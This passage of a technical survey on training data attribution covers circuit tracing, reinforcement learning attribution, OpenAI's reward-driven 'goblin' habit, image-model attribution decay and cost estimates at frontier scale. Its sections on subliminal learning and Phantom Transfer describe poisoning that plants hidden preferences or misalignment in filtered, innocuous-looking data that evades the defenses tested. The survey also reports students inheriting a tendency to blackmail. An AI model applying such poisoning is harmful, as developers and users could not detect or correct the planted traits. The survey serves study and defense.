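Matlin and colleagues tested this with unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget certain texts. Forgetting high-scoring texts about literature reduced the model's SocialIQA score more than forgetting random texts on the same topic. Similar tests worked on two other open models, though the influential groups differed between models.

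Matlin and colleagues call this partial causal validation, which seems right, because unlearning shows what the finished model depends on, but a model that had never read those texts might have learned the same skill from other texts. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released the model and data, also warns against reading the results as a simple recipe, such as adding literature to improve social reasoning.

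### Tracing a circuit to its training data

An investigator can also trace part of a model, rather than its output, to training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads, the components that let a language model continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time.

Their query measures how well a head does this, and they compute the gradients and curvature only for that head's parameters. This identifies the training examples that pushed the head toward its function. Chen, Luo and Pan applied the method to four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, during the part of training when the heads form. Because Pythia's data, data order and random seeds are public, they could repeat that part of training with small changes.

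Suppressing the updates from the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. The influential examples were full of repetition. They included XML, LaTeX, database records and nonsense strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

This is better causal evidence than either study of skills, since it comes from changing the data during pretraining. But the heads eventually became about equally strong whether the researchers removed or duplicated the examples. Even when they suppressed a random 95% of the examples, the heads still developed to some extent. The influential examples therefore mainly controlled how fast the heads formed. A developer could correctly say that certain files sped up a circuit's formation even if the model would have formed the circuit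 without them.

Chen, Luo and Pan also ran the method on OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They could only inspect the top-ranked examples for these models, because retraining would have taken too much computation.

### When the model writes its own training data

All these methods assume that the training data exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, much of the data consists of rollouts, the model's own recorded attempts at tasks, together with their rewards. The source of an unwanted behavior could then be any of several things, which the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models can illustrate:

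| Possible source | In the goblin case | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A rollout | One response that mentions a goblin, with its reward | Leave it out of the update and continue training |
| A reward rule | The rule that favored metaphors with creatures | Repeat the training without the rule |
| The environment, meaning the tasks, prompts and tools | Prompts that asked for a nerdy personality | Repeat the training without those prompts |
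| The starting model | Earlier training that made such metaphors possible | Start from a different model |

Even the first test is ambiguous, because changing one rollout changes what the model writes next. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of using a goblin metaphor. Each time it uses one, it gets a reward, and the update raises the chance halfway from its current value to 100%. Other responses get no reward and leave the chance unchanged. In the recorded run, the model writes two goblin responses in a row, so the chance rises to 60% and then to 80%.

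One way to measure the first response's contribution is to replay the log without the first update. The second goblin response stays in the log, so the chance rises from 20% to 60%. By this measure, the first response added 20 percentage points.

But without the first update, the model probably wouldn't have written a second goblin response. If a model without that update writes its own second response, it has a 20% chance of ending at 60% and an 80% chance of staying at 20%, for an average of 28%. With the first update, the average is 72%, so by this measure the first response added 44 percentage points.

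Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, analyzes this difference in general. He proves that replaying logs cannot always recover the second kind of effect, even if the investigator can replay every possible continuation, and he gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs. Logs are enough to recover the second effect if the model influences later data only through its choice of action, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the logs cover the relevant actions. A language model that answers a fixed set of prompts for a fixed grader may come close to meeting these conditions, but an agent whose actions change its later tasks may not if nobody knows exactly how they change.

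MAGIC would have the same limitation if someone applied it to such a run. It would differentiate through the logged updates with the later responses held fixed, so it could only estimate the replay effect.

### Attribution methods for reinforcement learning

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe their work as the first study of data attribution for online reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps learning from its own latest attempts. They studied PPO, a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of rollouts and training on it.

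Hu and colleagues avoid the problem of changing data by analyzing one round at a time. The batch is fixed within a round, so they can score each record in it with a version of TracIn. A record contains a situation, the action the model took, the reward, and an estimate of how much better the action was than usual. The query is either the probability of a certain action or an approximation of the model's expected reward.

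In a driving simulation, researchers traced how a car learned to slow down when it got too close to the vehicle ahead. Early in training, the influential records were those where slowing down had seemed to work well or another action had seemed to work badly, regardless of traffic. Later, they were mostly records of the car following another vehicle closely. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and mainly noise, so an investigator who looked only at the last round would have learned little about where the behavior came from.

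In a simple navigation game, many of the records that most held back learning contained a large error in the estimate of how good an action was, so training rewarded bad moves or punished good ones. Tracing can therefore help find errors in these estimates, even though the method scores only individual records.

In October 2026, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extended attribution over several rounds. Their target is the effect of removing one record from one update and then letting the model collect new data in every later round. To estimate it without retraining, they follow the resulting shift in the parameters through each later step:

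new shift = A × (current shift) + B × (shift at the start of the round)

Here A is the factor I − ηH from ordinary unrolled differentiation. B accounts for the change in the update caused by the different data a shifted model would collect.

Whether a training record seems helpful or harmful can depend on how far ahead researchers look. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu, Tang and colleagues found that some records that seemed harmful when judged only by the next update helped in the long run.

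The estimates were tested on two simulated robots by removing groups of records and retraining. The method's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.19 on one robot and 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. These correlations are weak, possibly in part because each retrained robot also collects new random data. Leaving out B made almost no difference, which suggests that changes in the data mattered little.

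That is hard to generalize because the test covered only two consecutive rounds. In the goblin example, the change in the chance of writing a second goblin response accounts for 16 of the 44 points after only one further response. Liu, Tang and colleagues warn that the effect of changed data may be larger in other settings.

They also used the scores to filter out harmful records during training. On six control tasks, filtering cut the number of rollouts needed to reach a given performance by 43% on average. When they trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text, it improved more than three times as fast with filtering as with standard training. The scores are therefore useful to developers, but faster training is not evidence that the method can explain a behavior in the finished model.

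Both methods rank records, but a developer may need to know which reward rule was responsible. A rule that slightly favors goblins affects thousands of rollouts, and its influence would be spread thinly across them. In principle, a developer could give each reward rule its own weight and compute the metagradient of the query with respect to that weight, though neither paper does this.

### How OpenAI traced a habit to a reward

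OpenAI traced ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" to its source but doesn't name any attribution method it used. After users complained about GPT-5.1's tone, the company counted certain words and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch. The word's concentration in the optional "Nerdy" personality later suggested where to look for the source.

OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning in which the model had attempted the same task with and without mentioning a goblin or gremlin. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs that mentioned them. Because this comparison controls for the task, it is reasonably good evidence that mentioning the creatures was itself rewarded.

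The link between this training and ordinary conversations is less certain. As mentions of goblins became more common during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from one setting to the other. A text search of the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with a surprising number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

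OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but it reports no experiment that repeated the training with only the reward changed. GPT-5.5 couldn't serve as that experiment, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Mentions of the creatures in ChatGPT dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March. But retiring it removed the prompt that encouraged playful language, so the drop is weak evidence of what the reward had taught the model.

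This behavior was also unusually easy to investigate, because mentions of goblins are simple to count. To study sycophancy in the same way, a developer would need a reliable classifier for it, and the classifier's mistakes would affect the comparison.

The feedback loop also makes tracing harder. OpenAI explains that one model's responses can become supervised fine-tuning data, which strengthens the habit. An influence function applied to GPT-5.5 might correctly identify fine-tuning examples that mention goblins without revealing the reward rule behind them. To trace those examples to the rule, an investigator would need to know which model wrote them and how the developer had trained that model. Even the text search worked only because the examples contained the telltale words, and a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it.

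## Behavior that no single training example explains

Ranking training examples by influence always produces a top-ranked example, even if no single example was responsible for the behavior. The model may have learned the same thing from several texts, or the outcome may have depended on chance. A behavior can also come from tiny contributions by every text in a dataset.

### Two copies of one document

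Suppose two identical web pages state that a village bridge opened in 1931, and nothing else in the corpus mentions the bridge. A model trained on either page learns the date. Let the query be 1 if the model gives the correct date and 0 if it doesn't.

| Pages in the training data | Query |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Each page has a leave-one-out effect of 1 − 1 = 0. The effect of removing a group, G, has the same form:

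effect of G = f(all the data) − f(all the data except G)

For the pair, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so the two pages together account for the whole answer, even though neither accounts for any of it alone.

Adding up individual scores doesn't solve the problem. In a smoother version of the example, the model gives the right date with a probability of 0 after reading no copies, 0.9 after one and 0.99 after two. These values fit the curve 1 − 10^(−w), where w is the total weight of the two pages. At w = 2 the slope is about 0.023, so an exact influence function gives each page a score of about 0.023. The sum predicts that the probability will fall by 0.046 if both pages are removed, but it actually falls by 0.99.

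Datamodels do better here because a quarter of random halves of the training data contain neither page. If we ignore the penalty on large scores, the fit gives each page 0.5 in the all-or-nothing version, so the two scores add up to the correct total of 1. With ten copies, only about one random half in a thousand contains none of them, so each copy gets a score of about 0.002 and all ten together get about 0.02. Data Shapley values would give each copy 0.1 and preserve the total, but only by averaging in models trained on very little data.

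Measuring the effect of the right group of examples avoids these problems, but the group has to be found first. A corpus of a million documents contains about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to test. A text search easily finds identical copies, but finding every document that teaches the same thing in different words is much harder. That may be why Luo and colleagues could delete the most influential examples of a model declining to answer without reliably changing how often it declined.

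The effect of one document can depend on another. If one page names a bridge's designer and another gives her nationality, a model may need both to say where the designer came from. Removing either page then makes the model answer incorrectly. If a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, each page has a leave-one-out effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, although removing both pages lowers the score by only 1.

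### Attribution decay in image generators

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published evidence that when a training set is large, often no single image in it noticeably affects a generated picture. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how they tested this on diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) explains that two diffusion models trained on the same data tend to produce similar pictures from the same random seed. Researchers can therefore remove some training images, generate the picture again from the same seed and look for differences.

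Retraining a model for every removed image would take too much computation, so Dai and Gifford built what they call a diffusion ensemble. It consists of many smaller models, each trained on a different slice of the data. At every step, the ensemble combines the outputs of all its members, an idea they had already proposed in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023). To remove an image, they switch off every member that trained on it.

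Suppose an ensemble has eight members and each image is in the training data of four. If the four trained on a particular image are switched off, that image has exactly zero influence on the picture the other four generate. No influence function can guarantee that. But switching off four members also discards what they learned from other images, so if anything, the test probably exaggerates how much one image matters.

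Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images, drawn from seven public collections that included faces, artworks and ordinary photographs. The ensembles generated pictures about as good, by standard measures, as those from 24 conventional diffusion models trained on the same data. They did poorly with little data but improved faster than the conventional models as the data grew.

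For each generated picture, the researchers made every alternative version that resulted from removing one piece of training data. They measured the distance from the original to the most different version, which they call the counterfactual radius:

radius = largest distance between the original and any version with one piece of data removed

The radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly in proportion to n^(−a) for n images and some positive constant a. If a were 0.5, a hundred times as many images would cut the radius to a tenth. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay, and they found it whether they compared the pictures' pixels or their meaning.

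Some decay is unsurprising, because one image is 0.4% of a set of 256 but only 0.0006% of a set of 160,000. But the decay persisted when the researchers removed the same fraction of the data at every size. To check whether the ensemble design was responsible, they also trained 1,282 separate models on a smaller scale with the data actually removed. The decay appeared in those models too, and in models that take text prompts.

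MIT reports that with enough training data, researchers can often remove every image by one artist, or every photograph of one person, without changing the picture a model generates. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows one picture from a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists, next to the versions that result from leaving out each artist in turn. Spider's Web's *AI tworzy obraz nie wiadomo z czego. Jest problem* points out that the finding doesn't rule out memorization. Earlier research showed that image generators can closely reproduce training images under some conditions.

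### Whether data that changes nothing contributed nothing

Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece didn't affect the output. If the same is true of every other piece, he sees little sense in attributing the output to any one of them.

The pages about the bridge are a counterexample to the first step. Removing either page alone changes nothing, but the model would not know the date if both were removed. Similarly, an image generator trained on two copies of a painting might reproduce it exactly, and would still do so if trained on only one of them. By Dai's reasoning, neither copy affected the reproduction.

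His second step holds up better, because the experiments support the weaker conclusion that no *single* copy was necessary for most pictures generated by models with large training sets. They don't show that the pictures are independent of the data, or that small contributions from many images don't add up. If fifty painters worked in the same style, leaving out one painter's work would probably change little, while leaving out the work of all fifty might remove the style from everything the model generates. Removing a fixed fraction of the data doesn't rule out this combined effect unless the removed images include all those that share the relevant feature.

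This matters for Gifford's proposal that companies use such methods to show that their outputs don't derive from individual works. A company could pass the test on a copied painting just by having a duplicate in another slice of the data. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, concludes more cautiously from the study that courts will need some other way to decide whether similarity is due to copying or coincidence.

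MIT describes whether attribution decays the same way in language models as an open question. Their training sets are far larger than 160,000 items, and many common facts and skills appear in thousands of documents, so much of their behavior probably doesn't depend on any single document. But a text corpus also contains many facts that appear only once, such as a birthday given on a single page, and adding a billion pages about other subjects doesn't provide another source for them.

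The retraining experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues supports both points, because deleting the exact copies stopped their language models from completing some sequences but not others. Text also changes less gradually than pictures. A small shift in probability can turn "15 June" into "3 July", whereas a small shift in a picture's pixels may be invisible. How far attribution decays in a language model therefore likely depends on the query.

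### Errors that come from chance

Even where one document does matter, its effect can vary between training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the error that a better attribution method could remove from the error due to this variation. For a given change to the training data, averaged over many training runs,

average of (prediction − result)² = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results

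Suppose a developer removes a document and retrains the model four times with different random seeds. The four models give a certain wrong answer with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.5. If an attribution method predicts 0.6, its average squared error is 0.06. Of this, (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 comes from the gap between the prediction and the average, and the remaining 0.05 is the variance between retraining runs. A method that correctly predicted the average of 0.5 would still have an error of 0.05.

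MAGIC eliminates variance by fixing all the randomness in training, so its attributions apply to only one training run. With a different seed, a document that was necessary in that run might be redundant because the model learned the same fact from another source.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the variation as something that training data can help to explain. The seed determines which outcome a particular run produces, but the data affects how widely the outcomes are spread. They therefore define an example's influence as the difference between two whole distributions of results, one from training with the example and one from training without it. They suggest several ways to measure the difference:

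- Mean influence is the change in the average result.
- Variance influence is the increase in the variance after the example is removed.
- Wasserstein influence measures how far the results would have to move, at a minimum, to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose that a model trained with a certain document always dates an event to 1914. Without the document, half of the training runs produce a model that answers 1904 and half produce one that answers 1924. The average answer is still 1914, so the document's mean influence is zero, and a method that predicts averages would not detect its effect. But the document made the answer reliable. Removing it raises the variance from 0 to 100, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of answers is 10 years.

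Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when they fitted a curve to a few dozen points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbor shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. They also identified handwritten digits whose removal would change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

To predict a distribution without retraining on the changed data, one method trains several models on the full dataset and uses unrolled differentiation to estimate how each model's parameters would shift if an example were missing. It updates this estimate during training, so it doesn't have to store earlier states. One run gives the effect of removing one example, or one chosen group, on any number of queries. MAGIC's backward pass instead gives the effect of every example on one query.

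The same analysis partly explains why influence functions work at all on neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, unrolled differentiation approaches influence functions as training gets longer, even if the loss has many minima. The demonstrations use small models, though, and estimating a distribution requires several training runs, which few developers could afford for a large language model.

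### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A behavior can also come from a dataset in which no individual example shows any sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers such as "(285, 574, 384, …)". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal, although the training data never mentioned owls.

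The same method transmitted misaligned behavior, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student also became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning, although the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The researchers report on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that language models prompted to look for the traits couldn't detect them reliably, and that reading many of the examples by hand revealed nothing.

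Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small training step on *any* output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher. A simplified version shows why the subject of the text doesn't matter. Suppose the teacher and student started as the same model, and v is the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's. Let the model's output on a text be a single number with gradient J. The two outputs then differ by about J·v. A step of gradient descent on half the squared difference moves the student's parameters by

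η × (J·v) × J

The dot product of that movement with v measures how much of it is toward the teacher, and equals η × (J·v)². A square is never negative, so no text can move the student away from the teacher, and almost every text moves it slightly closer. If 10,000 texts contribute equally, each is responsible for 0.01% of the movement. An influence function could estimate all those contributions correctly, but ranking the texts would still be useless because none contributes more than the others.

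The proof covers only one training step, while real training takes many. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* found that the gradients for imitating the teacher stayed aligned with those for acquiring its trait throughout training. According to *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, changing any one of many experimental settings can stop a trait from transferring, and nobody can yet reliably predict which traits will transfer.

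Subliminal learning seems to require a teacher and student with the same starting parameters. It occurred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think came from the same checkpoint, but it nearly disappeared when a Qwen model trained on text from GPT-4o. If so, outsiders could plant traits only in models that share a starting point with their own, which would limit the danger.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a version of the effect that works between unrelated models. They had a teacher model answer the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a standard fine-tuning dataset, with instructions to be concise and to feel positive about a target, such as Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 search patterns for the target. GPT-5.1-mini then rated each remaining answer three times, and they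 discarded any answer it rated as positive toward the target even once. Most of the remaining answers looked like ordinary short answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion.

They tested each student with 50 versions of a request to name its favorite person, country or similar. These are the success rates for three students trained on 20,000 answers from Gemma-3-12B:

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism | After training on clean answers |
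|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% | 0% |

None of the 11 defenses that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data stopped the attack consistently. In one, GPT-5.1-mini filtered the answers using a full description of the attack and the target. In another, it paraphrased every answer. The filter caught some clues, such as answers in the pro-UK dataset that said "bin liners" instead of "trash bags", but the preference remained after those answers were removed. A classifier trained to tell clean answers from those written for each of four targets was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options, so a single answer contains very little evidence of which target, if any, it was written for.

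The attack's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned answers, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. If that holds generally, deleting data is a poor way to trace this kind of behavior. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, so deleting half of one would leave the proportion at 100%. Replacing the answers with clean ones would lower the proportion and should reveal an effect that deletion misses.

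### GhostBusters: looking for the trait instead of the example

Such traits can come from ordinary development as well as from attackers. Developers often train one model (the student) on another model's answers to transfer its skills, a process called distillation. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* uses Gemma-3-27B, which often expresses negative emotion, to study whether students also inherit unwanted traits. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda summarized that work in *GhostBusters* in November 2026, writing that students inherited negative emotion, a tendency to blackmail and political censorship, and that filtering out the obvious examples didn't always prevent this.

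Rosser and colleagues note that a language model can often find the documents responsible for a behavior when those documents openly show it. They tested GradDiff, their method for finding hidden traits, on the poisoned and clean datasets from *Phantom Transfer*, where the poisoned trait is already known. GradDiff compares gradients instead of the wording of the answers. They report that it identified the trait without supervision, so nobody had to name the target.

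Simple statistics suggest why gradients could reveal something that no single answer does. Suppose every poisoned answer pulls the parameters in the same direction, but this pull is only 2% as large as the random variation between answers. The pull is undetectable in one answer. Averaging the gradients of n answers shrinks the random variation by a factor of √n but leaves the shared pull unchanged. With 10,000 answers, the pull is twice as large as the remaining variation.

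This result is useful because a method like GradDiff could produce a query about Reagan for an investigator who hasn't thought to ask a model about him. Like coverage analysis, the method doesn't require anyone to suspect the behavior first.

But the test was easier than a real investigation. *Phantom Transfer* provides a clean version of the data for comparison, which a developer with one suspicious dataset usually wouldn't have. Each poisoned dataset also has one planted target, while an ordinary teacher passes on many habits at once, most of them harmless. And naming a trait doesn't identify the answers that transmitted it. If the signal is spread over the whole dataset, there may be no small set of answers responsible for the trait.

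### Tracing groups, sources and whole datasets

An investigator who can't trace a behavior to one document may still be able to trace it to a group of documents. The calculations extend easily to groups, since the group effect is the leave-one-out effect with more data removed. It is harder to choose a group that includes all the interchangeable causes.

Attribution scores can help choose which group of training examples to remove. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, researchers used TRAK to rank the training images behind a generated picture, removed a group of the highest-ranked images and retrained the diffusion model. The retrained model produced a significantly different picture from the same seed. This method works if training examples that can substitute for one another all rank near the top, which is plausible for near-duplicates but less so for documents that teach the same thing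 in different ways.

A developer can avoid depending on the scores by grouping the data by source. With five sources, the developer can train a small model on every combination, which takes 32 runs, including one with no sources. The results show directly whether two sources are interchangeable or work only together. With 20 sources, this would take about a million runs, so the developer would have to test a sample of the combinations or merge some sources.

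The best way to group training examples depends on how the behavior arose. For the bridge, the group is every page that gives the date. For an artistic style, it may be a whole movement, since leaving out one artist often changes nothing. For a trait inherited from a teacher, it is everything the teacher wrote, though Draganov and colleagues found that answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, transmitted the preference much more strongly than other answers. With 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended prompts, the student named Catholicism in more than half of its responses, compared with less than a fifth for answers to moderately open-ended prompts. An investigator could therefore narrow the cause to a type of prompt without being able to identify a single responsible answer.

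The clean datasets provide the strongest causal evidence at this level. The same teacher answered the same kind of prompts without the instruction to favor a target, and students trained on those answers never named Reagan. The poisoned and clean datasets otherwise differed only in the filtering, so the teacher's instruction almost certainly caused the preference. To repeat that comparison on a real dataset, a developer would need a record of which model wrote the text and which instructions it was following.

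## Compute and storage costs at frontier scale

Tracing a behavior to a group of documents rarely takes less compute than tracing it to single documents, because most gradient-based methods score every document before adding up the scores for a group. A method that keeps compressed gradients for later use needs compute to calculate a gradient for every training document and estimate the curvature of the loss, storage for the results, and more compute to answer each query.

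To illustrate how large each part is, suppose a developer trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, in 20 billion documents averaging 1,000 tokens each.

### The four parts of the bill

**Gradients.** A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a network is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how the loss depends on each layer's output takes another two, and computing the gradients for the weights takes two more, for a total of six. For the hypothetical model, with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens, that is 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Computing a gradient for every document repeats these steps without updating the parameters, so it takes about as much compute as training the model again.

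Measured speeds give an estimate of how long this would take. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for attribution and tests it on Qwen models with up to 110 billion parameters. On four H200 processors, using gradient similarity with compressed gradients, the largest model processed 6.9 sequences of 512 tokens each per second. If the time grows in proportion to parameters and tokens, the trillion-parameter model would need about 6,500 processor-years, or 24 days on 100,000 processors. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $110 million. This is a very large extrapolation from a test that scored only 512 sequences and took little more than a minute.

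A sample of the data is usually enough to estimate curvature, so this part needs less computation. If the sample is 1% of the documents, EK-FAC's two passes would take 2% of the computation of a training run. Memory is the bigger problem. For a layer with equally many inputs and outputs, K-FAC's two matrices hold twice as many numbers as the layer has weights, and EK-FAC adds one more number per weight. A model with a trillion weights in such layers would therefore need to store about three trillion numbers, or 12 terabytes at four bytes each.

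*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes another attribution library, developed mostly at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. On one machine with eight A100 processors, the library could handle a 72-billion-parameter model with gradient similarity, but only a 14-billion-parameter model with EK-FAC. Compressing the gradients before estimating the curvature avoids most of EK-FAC's extra hardware demands. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used this approach to run a version of EK-FAC on their 110-billion-parameter model.

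At two bytes per number, a full gradient for a trillion-parameter model takes 2 terabytes. Storing one for each of 20 billion documents would take 40 zettabytes (40 billion terabytes), which is more than anyone could store. If random projection shrinks each gradient to 65,536 numbers, a document takes 131 kilobytes and the corpus takes 2.6 petabytes (2,600 terabytes). This is about 33 times the size of the text, assuming four bytes per token, but a large company could afford it. The projection reduces accuracy because it keeps only one number for about every 15 million parameters.

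A developer who knows the queries in advance can avoid storing the training gradients. *Bergson* includes a mode that computes each training gradient, compares it with the queries, saves only the scores, and discards the gradient. The scores for 1,000 queries would take 40 terabytes at two bytes each, and the gradients would need no compression. But every new batch of queries would need another pass over the training data.

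When gradients are stored, reading them from disk takes up most of the query time. In tests for *LoRIF*, LoGra took 782 seconds to compare 1,000 queries with 1.76 terabytes of gradients on one server. At that rate, 2.6 petabytes would take about two weeks, or 20 minutes if 1,000 servers shared the work. The gradients are read once for a whole batch, so 1,000 queries take little longer than one.

### Mixture-of-experts models

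These figures are for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into blocks called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. The formula for operations then counts only the parameters the model uses for each token. If the made-up model used 50 billion parameters per token, training and the gradient pass would each take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the dense figure.

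In a mixture-of-experts model whose router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, a document of 1,000 tokens may use nearly all of the experts. Its gradient then has entries for nearly every parameter, so storing full gradients would not take 20 times less space. The projected gradients still take 2.6 petabytes, because their size depends on the projection. Each expert receives only about 1/32 of the tokens, so estimating curvature is harder and requires a larger sample.

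The router also causes a problem that more hardware can't fix. Removing a document might make the router send a token to a different expert, and gradients don't capture that switch because they describe small, smooth changes.

Quirke and colleagues report that two attribution libraries, Bergson and the older Kronfluence, don't track the experts or the router in recent models that store all the experts' weights together. Using either library on such a model would leave out most of its parameters.

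### What each method would cost

The table gives rough costs for the dense trillion-parameter model. A "run" means 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The last column shows the linear datamodeling score (LDS) that Quirke and colleagues measured when they fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times.

| Method | Cost before any query | Cost of queries | Storage | LDS on GPT-2 |
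|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on subsets | Up to 1 run per subset | Almost none | 2 terabytes per model | Reference |
| MAGIC | The original run | 3 to 5 runs per query | Saved training states | 0.98 |
| SOURCE with six checkpoints | Curvature at each checkpoint | About 6 runs per batch | Six checkpoints and their curvature | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC without stored gradients | Curvature from a sample | About 1 run per batch | About 12 terabytes | 0.26 |
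| Projected gradients | About 1 run | Reading the stored gradients | 2.6 petabytes | 0.18 (TrackStar) |

Apart from retraining, projected gradients require the least compute per query in the table, but they are also the least accurate. Someone who needs an accurate answer about one suspected group of documents might do best to retrain the model once without that group. This takes at most one training run, which is less compute than a single MAGIC query, and it measures the effect instead of extrapolating. MAGIC is the better choice when nobody knows which documents to suspect, because its backward pass scores every document.

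The figure of 3 to 5 runs per query comes from Ilyas and Engstrom, whose training runs were far shorter than a frontier model's. For N training steps, their version of MAGIC uses computation proportional to N log N and saves a number of states proportional to log N. An alternative from Quirke and colleagues uses computation proportional to N but saves a number of states proportional to √N. Suppose the made-up model trained for a million steps. Each saved state holds the parameters and the Adam optimizer's two running averages, which take up 12 terabytes at four bytes per number. Ignoring constant factors, the original version would save about 20 states, or 240 terabytes, and the alternative would save 1,000, or 12 petabytes.

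Operation counts can also be a poor guide to running time, because software often uses processors inefficiently. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC took 15 minutes for one query on a small image classifier, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared accuracy and running time on three language models. They trained each one for only 16 steps on 512 short sequences, removed 50 of the sequences one at a time, and correlated the measured effects with each method's scores. Every method had one B200 processor with 183 gigabytes of memory, and 1 terabyte of disk space. These are the correlations, with the time for 64 queries:

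| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83 in 21 minutes | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.77 in 14 minutes | 0.28 in 7.8 hours | Out of disk space |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 in 17 seconds | 0.43 in 7 minutes | 0.40 in 57 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.52 in 34 seconds | 0.33 in 5 minutes | 0.37 in 6 minutes |
| AdamW formula, compressed | 0.76 in 28 seconds | 0.64 in 2 minutes | 0.63 in 3 minutes |

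The last row shows the formula that Deng and colleagues derived for the AdamW optimizer, applied to a random selection of the entries in each gradient. It did best and took the least time on the two larger models, so following the training run doesn't have to be slow. But 16 steps is a very short run, and the formula's errors grow with the number of steps. MAGIC's failures on the larger models reflect the limits of one machine, since more processors would have let it handle them.

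### LoRIF: storing two lists instead of a table

*LoRIF*, a paper from January 2026, reduces the resources needed for storage and queries. It builds on LoGra, which compresses a document's gradient in each layer to a small table of numbers. LoRIF approximates that table as one column multiplied by one row. For a table with 128 rows and 128 columns, this means storing 256 numbers instead of 16,384, a 64-fold reduction.

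This step loses a lot of detail. For GPT-2, one column and one row captured only 30% to 38% of the gradient's squared size. But the space saved lets LoRIF start from a much larger table. A table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns shrinks to 2,048 numbers, an eighth of what LoGra stores for its smaller table. In the paper's tests, compressing a large table usually gave better results than storing a small one in full.

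If a layer's compressed gradient has D numbers, its curvature matrix has D² entries, which take up 40 gigabytes when D is 100,000. LoRIF keeps only the r directions with the highest curvature, where r was 256 or 512 for the larger models. It divides the gradient by the curvature plus a damping constant, λ, in those directions, and by λ alone in the others. Storing the r directions takes D × r numbers, or about 0.2 gigabytes for the same D if r is 512.

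The LoRIF paper tests its method on the fine-tuning data of two openly released models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B. The last column shows how much the probability of the model's response rose after one extra training step on the highest-ranked examples.

| Model and data | Method | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million examples | LoGra | 1.76 TB | 782 seconds | 0.55% |
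| | LoRIF, smaller tables | 0.09 TB | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| | LoRIF, larger tables | 0.70 TB | 470 seconds | 0.99% |
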